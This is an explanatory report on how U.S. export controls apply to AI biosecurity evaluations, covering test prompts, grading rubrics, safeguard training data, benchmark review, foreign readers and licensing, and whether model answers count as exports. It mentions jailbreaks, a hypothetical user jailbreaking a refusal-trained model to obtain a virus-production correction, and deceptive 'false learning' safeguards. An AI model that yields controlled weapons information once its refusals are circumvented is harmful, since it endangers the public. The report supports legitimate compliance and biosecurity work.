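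Most prompts can be classified using that distinction. "How would someone produce ricin?" contains no technology, even though the answer might. A prompt that includes an unpublished protocol and asks why it failed does contain technology. A jailbreak is usually information about a language model rather than a pathogen, so it would normally be EAR99 unless it includes a dangerous example for the model to build on. If a Canadian red-teamer writes her own question about ricin, the model's reply might be a release to her, but the question would not be, because she already knew what it contained.

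A multiple-choice question usually tests one fact, and a reader without the answer key can't be sure which option is right. Some benchmarks still need closer review than others. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used two sets of questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting. The Virology Capabilities Test excludes explicitly hazardous material, while the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test concentrates on pathogens that experts chose for their potential use in biological weapons. Many such pathogens are on the Commerce list, so an unpublished question about growing one of them could contain controlled technology.

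Reports are easier to manage because the developer chooses what goes into them. "The model answered 14 of 20 production questions correctly" contains no information about how to produce anything. Problems can arise when the developer adds an example to make the score meaningful. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), asks developers to include a sample question and response. A sample about a harmless organism would usually meet that request without creating an export problem.

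### When the model gets it wrong

A low score doesn't by itself make an answer EAR99. Models often give a method that is mostly right but omits a step or gets one wrong, and the correct part can still meet the "required" test.

In the EAR's 400-megahertz example, a document that explained method D but not method E wouldn't be enough to reach the controlled speed, but D would still be "required" technology. Similarly, an answer that gives one of two steps peculiar to a listed virus can fall under 1E001 even though nobody could produce the virus from that answer alone.

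A completely false method probably isn't "required" for anything, because information can't be "peculiarly responsible" for a result that it would never produce. But the team has to know that the method is false, and it may take a specialist to tell. An official might also classify a plausible answer without laboratory proof that it works, as the expert did in the Law Reform Institute's tests of public models.

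It is prudent to treat a plausible, specific answer about a listed agent as controlled until a specialist has found every part of it worthless. A grade of "incorrect" isn't enough, because graders often give no credit for an answer with a single serious error.

### Why the grading guide may be more sensitive than the answers

Graders use a grading guide to recognize good answers, so the experts who write it have to get it right. A detailed guide may list every step that a good answer should contain, in one place and with the mistakes already removed. A model might mention three of those steps in one conversation and a different two in the next.

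Developers use detailed grading guides. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes long-form biological risk questions with detailed answer rubrics. Another OpenAI dataset has 70 open-answer questions about expertise that few people have, each with its own rubric. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic ran a trial in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, and Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric that assessed key steps. These descriptions don't show whether any rubric contained unpublished methods, so they don't establish that any of the rubrics needed a license.

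The wording of a grading guide can change its classification. "Award two points if the answer identifies the main obstacle to production" discloses no technology. "Award two points if the answer says that the main obstacle is X and that Y overcomes it" may disclose technology if X and Y are unpublished and peculiar to a listed agent. Only a grader who already knows the answer can use the first version, but a less specialized grader, or another model, can use the second. Developers who want cheaper grading therefore have a reason to write more sensitive guides.

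OpenAI used a language model to grade the long-form answers. Fewer people need to read the grading guide when grading is automatic, but an engineer who can open the grading prompt can also see the guide.

If experts built the guide entirely from published papers, each fact in it is public, although the method as a whole may not be. Experts can do much of the export review while writing the guide if they note the published paper behind each point and mark any point that comes from their own unpublished experience.

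### Labeled examples for safeguards

"Mitigation data" covers several kinds of material that don't all carry the same risk. Refusal training examples typically pair a dangerous request with a refusal. They contain no dangerous answer, so most would be EAR99. A list of keywords for filtering documents would also be EAR99, as would rules that describe forbidden topics in general terms.

A misuse classifier is harder to build without sensitive material. If it screens answers as well as prompts, it needs examples of harmful answers, and the most realistic ones come from earlier tests. Copying an unpublished answer about producing Nipah virus into the dataset and labeling it "harmful" does not change the answer's export classification. A dataset of 50,000 examples may include only a few like that, but anyone who receives the whole file receives them too.

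The label itself usually reveals little, because "harmful" can apply to a correct method, a dangerous failure or a rambling answer on a forbidden subject. But if engineers sort answers into "harmful but wrong" and "harmful and workable", a reader can learn from the labels which methods to trust, much as they could from a grading guide.

The Frontier Model Forum describes an experimental safeguard called false learning, in which developers train a model on plausible but incorrect instructions so that a would-be attacker gets a method with a subtle flaw. A convincing fake would need many correct steps around the flaw, so the training data could contain controlled technology even though the developer designed the method to fail. A separate note explaining each flaw would be even more sensitive, because a reader could use it to repair the method.

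Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by using public material. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested a method for making models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. For biology, it used papers from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research. The method cut one small model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would score 25%. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.5% to 57%.

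That result shows that at least one safeguard could work on an early model without confidential examples, but public papers may not be enough to train a classifier for today's models, which may produce methods that appear in no paper. The Forum also notes that people can reverse unlearning with modest effort. A team that needs real answers can keep them in a separate file that fewer people can read, and give most engineers examples about harmless organisms.

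### How the WMDP team checked a public benchmark

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, from the same paper, is the clearest public example of export review in AI biosecurity testing. It was released in March 2024 and has 4,157 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Li and colleagues wanted anyone to be able to use it, so they had to measure dangerous knowledge without publishing it.

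They did this mainly by choosing questions about knowledge that comes before, resembles or is part of the truly hazardous information. In biology, for example, the team included published research on enhancing pathogens and laboratory techniques for reconstructing viruses, but left out additional material on releasing potential pandemic agents. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a later paper on removing dangerous material from training data, describes the biology questions as related to biological threats "yet harmless".

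Subject experts then flagged any question they thought sensitive, and the team dropped it at once. Two additional experts checked each question in biology and chemistry, where most of the concerns lay, for sensitive information. Finally, the team assessed whether publication would comply with U.S. export controls, including the ITAR and the EAR, with guidance from outside lawyers.

Li and colleagues say that this process removed export-controlled information. In describing it, they don't say how many questions they removed or how they interpreted "required", and they don't mention a ruling from State or Commerce. Other developers can therefore copy the sequence of checks but not the legal reasoning.

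The expert and legal reviews also used different criteria. An expert may reject a question because its answer would help an attacker, even if that answer is in a library book and no export rule covers it. Information about releasing a natural agent is an example, because 1E001 doesn't cover use. An export lawyer may worry about a routine production detail that no expert would flag.

For a public benchmark, the ITAR are probably the main legal concern, because State holds that authors need approval before they publish technical data. The EAR matter more for questions the team rejects, because once it decides to keep a question secret, it can no longer rely on an intention to publish when it shows that question to a foreign colleague. Rejected questions may therefore need tighter access controls than the benchmark.

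### What newer benchmarks give as their reasons

Newer benchmarks also withhold material, but their stated reasons tend to concern misuse rather than export law. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a benchmark of 107 tasks for AI agents, publishes only one pair of example tasks and restricts access to the full set, citing "accepted biosecurity research practice". *BioDisclose* (2026), which tests whether models reveal dangerous biomedical information under pressure, keeps its unredacted high-risk prompts and most severe answers under controlled access to limit misuse.

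*BioDisclose* asks applicants for their research purpose, intended use, data-handling plans, and institution, but doesn't list nationality or immigration status. A German virologist and an Israeli virologist at the same American university could give identical answers, although one might need a license that the other doesn't. A benchmark that follows these rules could therefore protect its data well and still release controlled information to someone who needs a license to see it.

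STREAM (McCaslin et al.) recommends that developers leave sensitive details out of public reports and give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety or security institute, because publishing them could help attackers. This makes sense for safety, but sending controlled details to Britain's AI Security Institute would be an export, so a developer would need to check their classification first.

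Readers can't easily tell why developers leave details out of their public reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, and found that each included useful details missing from the others. Different legal advice could explain some of that variation, but so could differences in testing or house style. McCaslin and colleagues quote Anthropic's promise to release key information about its evaluations "not including sensitive details", a phrase that could cover export concerns without naming them.

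The government has since applied export controls to entire models. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an emergency U.S. directive barred foreign nationals from using those two models in 2026, and Anthropic responded by shutting them down for everyone. Such an order restricts access to a model regardless of what it outputs, so it doesn't help a tester classify a transcript.

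### Could a language model do the classifying?

Developers with thousands of conversations to review have reason to use a model to classify them. *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, offers some early evidence on how well models classify items. IAPS asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to classify a few example items, with no special setup except a tool for looking up federal regulations.

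The results were promising. The model combined the Commerce Control List with definitions elsewhere in the EAR, converted units correctly and recognized an Nvidia circuit board from a picture. It also correctly classified a chipmaking machine even though the researcher had mistyped the machine's model number. But IAPS assessed the answers qualitatively and reported no accuracy rate. It calls for more tests with realistic documents, more varied items and models from several companies.

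IAPS also found that the model sometimes relied on hints. In one case, it matched the figures in the item's description to the thresholds in a particular entry. That is a serious limitation for biosecurity work, because most pathogen entries have no thresholds. Deciding whether a step is specific to Nipah virus requires knowledge of how laboratories handle related viruses, and deciding whether it is public requires a search of the literature. Correctly classifying a circuit board is weak evidence that a model can do either. Just Security is more pessimistic, arguing that current automated systems can't reliably make judgments that combine technical detail, legal categories, public availability and the recipient's identity.

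IAPS sets a standard of zero errors and argues that having people review a model's classifications wouldn't save labor, because checking a classification takes as much work as making one. That argument is persuasive for BIS, which issues a formal answer on each item, but a developer could instead use a model to send every conversation that might concern a listed agent to a specialist, who would classify it. Sending too many would waste the specialist's time, but missing one could lead to an unlicensed export.

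A developer could measure how often the model misses controlled transcripts by having specialists classify a few hundred old ones, then running the model on the same set. The set should include partly wrong answers, disguised agent names and methods spread over several messages. Until the developer has done this check, it would be safer to use the model to decide which transcripts a specialist reads first than to let it clear any for release.

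## Who may see controlled test material, and what licenses are needed?

A U.S. person in the United States can read any unclassified test material without an export license. Most readers from Australia Group countries can also read EAR-controlled pathogen information without a license, unless it concerns ricin or saxitoxin. The ITAR require State Department approval for nearly every foreign reader of technical data, and the department considers every citizenship the reader has ever held.

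### Which country counts

The Bureau of Industry and Security tells exporters that the deemed-export rule doesn't apply to U.S. permanent residents, so a Chinese citizen with a green card can read a file that a British colleague with a work visa can't. Someone who has applied for a green card isn't exempt until the government grants it.

If the reader is a foreign person, the developer has to decide which country the release goes to. Under the EAR, it is the person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency", according to the August 2026 text on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) website. BIS gives the example of an Indian citizen with permanent residency in the United Kingdom. A release to her counts as a release to the United Kingdom as long as she keeps that residency, or if she becomes a British citizen and keeps her Indian citizenship.

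India and the United Kingdom both belong to the Australia Group, so her move wouldn't matter for most pathogen information. But a Chinese citizen who became a permanent resident of Germany would no longer need a license to read about producing Nipah virus. A German who later took Israeli citizenship would need a license for documents he could previously read without one, even if he kept his German passport.

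A person's status is sometimes uncertain, for example because of a possible link to a weapons program. The developer should then ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which considers the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties, according to the agency's *Deemed exports*.

Under the ITAR, a release to a foreign person counts as an export to every country in which that person "has held or holds citizenship or holds permanent residency". Past citizenship therefore counts, even if the person gave it up 30 years ago, but past permanent residency does not. Neither the ITAR rule nor the EAR rule mentions place of birth, though many people acquire a citizenship at birth.

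In February 2022, the Department of State proposed to count only current citizenships and residencies. It had concluded from experience that a former citizenship shouldn't automatically turn a release into an export to that country. It also wanted to allow more former citizens of certain countries to take part in ITAR work. The proposal was not in force in September 2026, when the copy of the ITAR in Lexaris, a legal database, still contained the words "has held".

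The EAR and ITAR treat former citizenship differently, which can decide whether someone joins a test. Suppose a Canadian virologist was born a Chinese citizen and gave up that citizenship when she naturalized. She counts as Canadian under the EAR, but under the ITAR, showing her technical data is an export to both Canada and China, and State normally refuses applications involving Chinese nationals. The 2022 proposal would have treated her as only Canadian, but it would not have helped someone who still held both citizenships.

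### Five readers and two pages

Suppose five readers ask a developer in San Francisco for two pages of the Nipah file. Page three corrects a step specific to producing the virus, so it is EAR technology under 1E001. Page five explains how to prepare the virus in a listed physical form, so it is ITAR technical data. Neither page is public, and nothing suggests any reader wants to make a weapon.

| Reader | Page three (EAR) | Page five (ITAR) |
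|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen with a U.S. green card | No license | No license |
| British employee in San Francisco on a work visa | No license | DDTC license |
| Canadian employee in San Francisco who has been an Iranian citizen since birth | No license, because her Canadian citizenship is more recent | DDTC license, which State would normally refuse because of Iran |
| Brazilian contractor in San Francisco on a work visa | BIS license | DDTC license or agreement |
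| The UK AI Security Institute in London | No license | DDTC license or agreement |

The Canadian's result on page three depends on the order in which she acquired her citizenships. If she had been born Canadian and become Iranian later, the release would count as a release to Iran and the developer would need a license. The developer needs a license for the Brazilian because Brazil isn't in the Australia Group.

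All four foreign readers would need authorization from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) if page three were about producing ricin. BIS's *Export Control Revisions for Australia, United Kingdom, United States (AUKUS) Enhanced Trilateral* (2024) removed some EAR license requirements for Australia and the United Kingdom, but it kept the requirement for information about producing ricin. AUKUS is the three countries' defense partnership.

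The table also applies only if the readers stay where they are. If the British employee downloads page three during a trip to Singapore, the developer has sent it to Singapore, regardless of her nationality. Singapore is outside the Australia Group.

If the EAR require no license, the developer can share the page immediately. It should still record the reader's status and why it concluded that no license was required.

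### The EAR exception for governments

A license exception lets an exporter proceed without a license if the exporter meets fixed conditions. The eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* sets out License Exception GOV, the exception most relevant to government testing.

One part of GOV covers items for official use by a "cooperating government" within the territory of any cooperating government. The British institute wouldn't need it for page three but might need it for a page on ricin. Singapore's government also counts as cooperating, even though it is outside the Australia Group. A Singaporean government laboratory might therefore be able to receive page three under GOV, but a private company there could not. A university-hosted institute might have trouble showing that it is a government agency.

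Exporters can't use License Exception GOV to send cooperating governments items on a particular list of those barred from another exception, STA. Before relying on GOV for pathogen information, a developer has to check the information's ECCN against that list.

Bloomfield and colleagues describe GOV as an option for foreign agencies that work with the United States or an ally on biodefense or counterproliferation. But its paragraph for companies that support a U.S. government cooperative program with another government excludes items controlled for chemical and biological weapons reasons. Most pathogen information is controlled for those reasons, so a company in such a program would have to qualify under another paragraph.

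No EAR license exception can authorize the release of page five. *License Exceptions*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), says that items under another agency's exclusive jurisdiction need that agency's authorization. BIS can also revoke an exception without notice, which is a risk for a developer that relies on one for a long testing program.

### Sharing with CAISI

U.S. developers may also want to share results with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing center. Federal agencies are U.S. persons, so giving page three or page five to CAISI in the United States is not an export in itself, but it can still be a release if a foreign national on CAISI's staff reads the page.

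Under GOV, a federal agency can receive or send EAR items for its own official use, or to carry out a lawful U.S. program with foreign governments. The GOV paragraph that allows this does not exclude biological items. The agency's support contractors can also qualify if they work in a government facility or under the direct supervision of a federal employee. CAISI might therefore be able to share a controlled EAR document with a foreign government institute as part of a joint program, even when the developer couldn't send it directly.

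GOV is unavailable when an agency acts only as a "transmittal agent" for someone outside the government, so the developer can't rely on it just by having CAISI forward the document. CAISI would need its own official reason to share it.

Another paragraph authorizes transfers of technology "in furtherance of a contract" between the exporter and a federal agency, if the contract provides for that technology. An evaluator with a CAISI contract could argue that this lets its Brazilian contractor read page three, though a voluntary testing arrangement might not count as a contract. The paragraph excludes some military technology but doesn't mention biology. Asking BIS first would still be sensible, because the exclusion in the paragraph on cooperative programs suggests that BIS didn't intend GOV to cover biological items freely.

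The ITAR have a separate exemption for some transfers by or for the U.S. government, so an arrangement that works for page three might not work for page five.

### Getting a BIS license

If no exception fits, the developer needs a license before the Brazilian contractor can see the controlled material. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy*, officials review each application individually and refuse a license if the transfer would make a "material contribution" to the design, production or use of a biological weapon. They consider the end use, the risk of diversion, the reliability of the people involved and the importing country's record on nonproliferation, among other things.

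A safety test should meet those criteria fairly well. The developer can explain that the contractor will read and grade a model's answers on a company computer, and that the company will use the results to improve its safeguards. An application for a Chinese citizen must also satisfy a second review policy, and BIS normally denies applications for Russia and Belarus.

According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, each deemed-export application covers one foreign person and includes a résumé, which officials assess for diversion risk. The developer must keep that person away from the controlled work while the application is pending. BIS can require specific security measures as a condition of approval.

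A multiyear license saves the developer from applying again for every test, but it is hard to describe in advance what a model might produce. If a license covers technology for producing certain listed viruses and the model unexpectedly gives an answer about a listed toxin, the license may not cover that answer. An application that describes the kinds of information a testing program might produce would be more useful than one based on a single transcript.

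### Getting State Department approval

For page five, the developer applies to DDTC. It would normally have to register first, and an AI company that has never worked with arms may not have done so. An "empowered official" signs the application. This official must be a U.S. person, directly employed by the applicant or a subsidiary, who has management authority, understands the rules and can refuse to sign without being penalized.

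The two main forms of approval are a license and a technical assistance agreement. A license permits the export of specific items or services. A technical assistance agreement is a contract that DDTC approves for sharing technical data or providing defense services. A license would generally suit the developer's British employee, who needs to read particular material. An agreement would suit the London institute better if the developer's biologists planned to discuss the answers with its staff over several months.

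Whether the Brazilian contractor counts as a company's "regular employee" under the ITAR depends on how he works. A contractor can qualify if he works for the company full time, exclusively and over the long term, at its facilities and under its control. He must also sign a nondisclosure certification, and any staffing agency can have no role in his work beyond supplying him. A consultant who grades answers for three AI companies wouldn't meet that test, so he would probably need a separate arrangement.

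### Why Canadians and Britons still need approval

According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the ITAR exemptions for Canada and for Australia and the United Kingdom both exclude information about biological agents, so neither covers page five.

The Canadian exemption would be a poor fit for a Canadian employee in San Francisco. Canadian citizenship alone isn't enough, because the exemption generally covers items for end use in Canada by government authorities or by people and companies registered there.

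The AUKUS exemption also has a list of eligible recipients, called Authorized Users, with more than 700 in Australia and the United Kingdom, according to DLA Piper's *Department of State publishes final rule finalizing AUKUS defense trade ITAR exemption* (2026). The final rule of December 30, 2025 clarified that British national government departments and agencies are Authorized Users even if the list doesn't name them. That probably helps the AI Security Institute receive some defense information, but not page five, because the exemption doesn't cover technology on its separate Excluded Technology List.

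The State Department found that this list had made only 18% of the license requests it received during one three-month period ineligible for the exemption. The exclusions are therefore a limited problem for most defense trade, but they remove the exemption's entire benefit for biological technical data.

A developer may still get a faster decision. Starting in September 2024, State expedited all applications for exports to Australia and the United Kingdom while companies were learning to use the exemption. It now expedites only applications that meet separate criteria in section 126.15, so the London institute should check whether its application qualifies.

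### Who can read the file in London?

Suppose the institute in London has received page three without a license and wants to show it to a Brazilian on its permanent staff. She may not need a license, even though she has the same nationality as the contractor in San Francisco.

The EAR normally treat a release of technology abroad to a citizen of a third country as a "deemed reexport" to that person's country. However, an organization outside the United States can share technology it was authorized to receive with a permanent and regular employee if the release stays within permitted territory, the organization's procedures effectively prevent diversion, and one of several further conditions is met. For example, an employee of a British institute could hold a British government security clearance, or the institute could screen her, have her sign a nondisclosure agreement and keep the records.

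This rule covers only releases by organizations outside the United States, so the San Francisco developer can't use it for its Brazilian contractor, however carefully it screens him. The result is odd because the developer may know the contractor better than it knows anyone in London.

The ITAR have a similar provision in section 126.18 for employees of foreign organizations. Once State has approved the original transfer, this provision could help the London institute share page five internally. The screening covers "substantive contacts" with restricted countries, such as regular travel, business ties or a salary from there. Someone who has such contacts with certain countries is presumed to pose a risk, unless State decides otherwise.

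### Encrypted storage and shared passwords

Storing either page on a foreign server isn't an export if the developer encrypts the file properly. The Department of State (2019) added this rule to the ITAR, and the EAR have a similar one. The information must be unclassified, and the encryption must meet U.S. government standards or be comparably strong. The developer also can't intentionally store the file in certain restricted countries.

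The encryption must be end to end, meaning that the file stays encrypted between the sender and the intended recipient and nobody else has the means to decrypt it. The arrangement doesn't qualify if a cloud company holds the key, but if the company holds only the encrypted file, its foreign technicians can maintain the server without receiving controlled information. Under the ITAR, the intended recipient must also be either the sender, a U.S. person in the United States, or someone with authorization, according to the eCFR's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*.

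The encryption rule works better for an archive than for a live test. A model usually has to process a prompt in readable form, so the rule wouldn't cover a test on a server in Ireland that decrypts the text. The simplest solution is to run sensitive tests in the United States and limit who can see the inputs and outputs. A server in California isn't enough if an engineer in Singapore can log in and read the transcripts.

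The ITAR and the EAR also treat passwords differently. Suppose an administrator gives the British employee a password that decrypts a folder containing page five, but she never opens it. The ITAR require authorization before the administrator gives her the password if it could enable her to see the technical data. The EAR require authorization only if the administrator knows that sharing the password would result in an unauthorized release. A team that gives everyone access to a shared folder and relies on them not to look therefore takes a much greater risk with ITAR data than with EAR data.

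A U.S. person can cause an export without sharing controlled test material with anyone. If she takes an encrypted copy to London and opens it in her hotel, the ITAR treat decrypting it abroad as a release. Exemptions cover some work travel, but she should check their conditions before travelling.

### Technology control plans

A technology control plan is a written set of rules on who can see controlled information and how an organization keeps it from everyone else. Defense contractors, chipmakers and universities have used such plans for decades. According to Just Security, BIS expects a plan to cover management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

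In a biosecurity test, the plan might split the Nipah file into two folders. U.S. persons and readers from Australia Group countries could open the EAR folder once someone had checked it for ricin and saxitoxin material. Only U.S. persons and people with State Department approval could open the ITAR folder. New transcripts would go into the stricter folder until someone had classified them. A grader would check which folder an answer came from before discussing it with a colleague, since reading it aloud is also a release.

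An employee with access to an unreleased AI model may be able to generate controlled information that was not in any of the company's files. Companies in other industries log who opened which stored files, but Just Security recommends that AI companies instead log what employees ask the model and what it answers. The logs would help a company investigate a suspected violation and disclose it to the government. They could also contain controlled information, so the people who review them need the same clearance as the testers.

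Just Security proposes matching the depth of screening to the job. Most employees would be checked only for their status and against government blacklists. People who run biological tests would also answer questions about foreign contacts, and the few who could copy a model's weights or disable its safeguards would be screened more closely and continually. This is more sensible than treating everyone from one country alike, but screening doesn't replace a license, so a Brazilian with a clean record would still need one to see the controlled material.

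State law can also restrict background checks. In California, where most leading U.S. AI companies have their headquarters, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a job applicant must describe the inquiry, get the applicant's written permission and let the applicant request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment shouldn't be shared with the candidate. A June 2026 presidential memorandum lists personnel vetting among the ways the government may help AI companies, which could allow the most sensitive findings to stay within the government.

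Some employees may have to stay out of certain tests regardless of the plan. Just Security points out that a developer can't always know in advance whether an answer will fall under the EAR or the ITAR. Because State normally refuses approval for Chinese nationals, the developer may need to keep them away from tests designed to elicit weapons information. They could still work on the same model's coding or translation abilities. In June 2026 the government went much further and briefly restricted all foreign access to two Anthropic models.

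### The professor who shared data with his students

At least one academic has gone to prison for ignoring these rules. John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, worked on a U.S. Air Force project to control the flight of drones. He gave two graduate students, one from China and one from Iran, access to technical data from the project. He also took project material on a trip to China, although the university's export control officer had warned him that the work was controlled.

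A jury convicted Roth in 2008, and the judge sentenced him to four years in prison. In *United States v. Roth* (2011), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit upheld the conviction. It held that prosecutors had to prove Roth knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the items were on the Munitions List.

Roth's students worked for him at an American university, much as a foreign red-teamer might work for an AI company in San Francisco, but that didn't protect him. However, he had a military contract and a clear warning, so his case is a poor guide to what would happen to a tester who honestly misclassifies an ambiguous transcript. It is closer to the case of a manager who shows page five to the whole team after the company's export lawyer has said it needs approval. That manager could not use never having read Category XIV as a defense.

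### Testing with U.S. persons only

A developer can avoid most of these licenses by letting only U.S. persons in the United States handle controlled material. This is quick to arrange and doesn't require anyone to predict what the model will output. But it may make the test worse, because the person who best understands a particular virus might be German, Canadian or British.

The size of that loss is hard to estimate. Just Security cites a CSET finding that about 70% of leading U.S.-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated in July 2023. It also cites the Global AI Talent Tracker, which found that 38% of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024, had earned their undergraduate degrees in China. The field depends heavily on people from abroad, but these figures overstate how many a U.S.-persons rule would exclude. Some of those researchers have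 since become citizens or permanent residents, and some of the foreign-educated have always been American. The figures also cover only AI researchers, and a biosecurity test needs virologists too.

The EAR usually don't require a developer to exclude all foreign persons from a test, since Canadian, British and EU experts can read most pathogen information without a license. A developer would lose less expertise by forming a small team of U.S. persons for material that might fall under the ITAR and keeping a mixed team for everything else. The mixed team could also write questions, work on harmless stand-ins and review results that contain only scores.

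The weakness of this arrangement is that the smaller team would do some of the hardest work, because the ITAR material concerns altered and specially prepared agents, where misjudging the model's answer could matter most. It may be worth seeking approval for one or two foreign specialists well before the test.

### "U.S. persons" does not mean "U.S. citizens"

Bloomfield and colleagues describe the option of limiting testing "to U.S. citizens only". A developer that put those words in a job advertisement could violate the Immigration and Nationality Act, which forbids employers with four or more workers from discriminating by citizenship status when they hire or fire. The Act protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most people who recently became permanent residents.

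The Immigration and Nationality Act allows employers to discriminate by citizenship status when another law, a regulation or a government contract requires it. Export controls usually don't require it, because permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum all count as U.S. persons, as citizens do. An employer therefore has no export-control reason to prefer a citizen over a refugee for a job that involves reading controlled test material. A classified government contract might require that preference.

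The Justice Department has penalized companies that confused the two. In 2018, the law firm Clifford Chance agreed to pay $132,000 after it allowed only U.S. citizens to work on a document-review project involving ITAR data. In 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the department found that it had made permanent residents show a foreign passport for its export checks. The department sued SpaceX that year for allegedly refusing to hire refugees and people granted asylum, but dropped the case in 2025.

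The rule on citizenship status does not protect someone on a temporary work visa, so a developer that declines to hire the Brazilian contractor to avoid applying for a license probably doesn't violate it. Rejecting everyone with a Brazilian background would be legally riskier, because federal law separately forbids discrimination by national origin. Export controls also give a company no reason to keep an American citizen born in China away from a file that her American-born colleagues can read.

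Employers still have to ask about nationality because they can't apply the EAR or ITAR to a foreign person without knowing it. A careful developer would first ask every candidate for a role with controlled material whether they are a U.S. person, without asking which kind. It would then ask only those who answer no about their citizenships and residencies. It would also keep those answers separate from the form that proves a new employee's right to work, because combining the two was part of what got General Motors into trouble.

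## Is a model's answer to a user an export by its developer?

A model's answer is probably an export by its developer if it contains information subject to export controls and the user is abroad or is a foreign person in the United States. That follows from the definitions in the EAR and the ITAR, but the agencies haven't confirmed it in guidance. The Commerce Department first used export controls to restrict the use of an AI model in June 2026, when it restricted two whole models rather than particular answers. It withdrew the order 18 days later, and no court ruled on whether the order was legal.

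### Weights, access and answers

Suppose a virologist in Singapore asks an American company's model why a step in producing Nipah virus keeps failing. The model gives her the same unpublished correction that appears on page three of the Nipah file. The company might have exported the model's weights, access to the model, or the answer, and the EAR treat each differently.

The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. The virologist never receives them, because they stay on the company's servers. The company would export the weights if it sent a copy to an evaluator in London. Letting a foreign employee in California work directly with the weights is probably a deemed export, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the June 2026 order.

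Whether exporting weights requires a license depends partly on ECCN 4E091, which the AI Diffusion Rule created in January 2025 for the weights of certain advanced models. BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, and lawyers have since described the rule's status in different ways. The Harvard essay treats it as rescinded. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says only that Commerce announced it "would rescind" the rule, and the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers to a "non-enforcement policy."

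The more cautious descriptions are safer to follow. None of these accounts cites a published rule removing the entry, a press release can't repeal a regulation, and BIS's section on classification requests still mentions 4E091. A developer should assume that the entry formally exists but that BIS doesn't enforce it, and should check the current list before sending weights abroad. If BIS removes the entry, unpublished weights would generally be EAR99 unless another entry covers them.

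Access means using the model without receiving a copy. BIS addressed a similar question about cloud computing in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. As Mayer Brown summarizes them, remote use of software isn't an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies have widely relied on these opinions, and BIS still posts them on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS doesn't already have that power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes write a power into law to settle a dispute over whether it already exists.

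An answer is information, so the usual questions about its content apply. If the correction is unpublished and "required" for producing Nipah virus, 1E001 covers it and exporting it to Singapore requires a license. The virologist has then received controlled technology, even though she never had the weights and BIS's cloud opinions suggest that her access to the model alone wasn't an export.

| What the user receives | Is it an export under the EAR? | Does it need a license? |
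|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | Yes, if it goes abroad | On paper, if 4E091 covers the model, but BIS isn't enforcing that entry |
| Use of the model | No, by analogy with BIS's cloud opinions; yes, according to the June 2026 order | Only if Commerce imposes a requirement |
| An answer | Yes, if it contains information subject to the EAR and goes to a foreign reader | If a list entry covers it and the reader's country requires a license, or if a conduct rule applies |

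### Who is the exporter?

The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with the authority to "determine and control" the sending of an item out of the country. Just Security's article on model outputs argues that this describes the developer, at least when the same company builds a model and offers it to users. The virologist in Singapore is the recipient, so she can't be the exporter. The company gave her an account and decides how to screen users and which answers to block. The ITAR don't define "exporter" but use the word for whoever controls a transfer and has to get it authorized.

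Suppose the company had trained the model to refuse questions about producing Nipah virus, and the virologist used a jailbreak. Just Security argues that this wouldn't automatically excuse the company, because civil liability doesn't depend on intent.

The company could reply that it hadn't "determined" to send anything. If a burglar steals a drawing from a locked office and mails it to Singapore, most people would call the burglar the exporter. A jailbreak is somewhat different, because the company's own system writes the answer and sends it to an account the company opened. The argument is stronger if the user also broke into someone else's account. Even if the argument fails, good safeguards should help the company when Commerce considers culpability in setting a fine.

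The developer isn't always the exporter. If an American in Ohio asks the same question, the model's answer to her isn't an export. If she then emails it to Singapore, she is the exporter. A software firm that builds a product on another company's model may also be responsible, because it chooses its own customers. Just Security's analysis excludes open-weight models. Users run copies of these on their own computers, so it is harder to say that the developer sent them the answer.

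The argument is legally plausible but very hard to act on. A developer would have to classify each answer as the model writes it and know who is reading it. Just Security gives the example of a transfer that may need no license for a Canadian in Canada, may need one for a South African in the United States, and may be forbidden for a Russian in Russia. Users can lie about their nationality and location. Blocking every subject on the control lists would avoid the problem but make the model much less useful for ordinary engineering and science.

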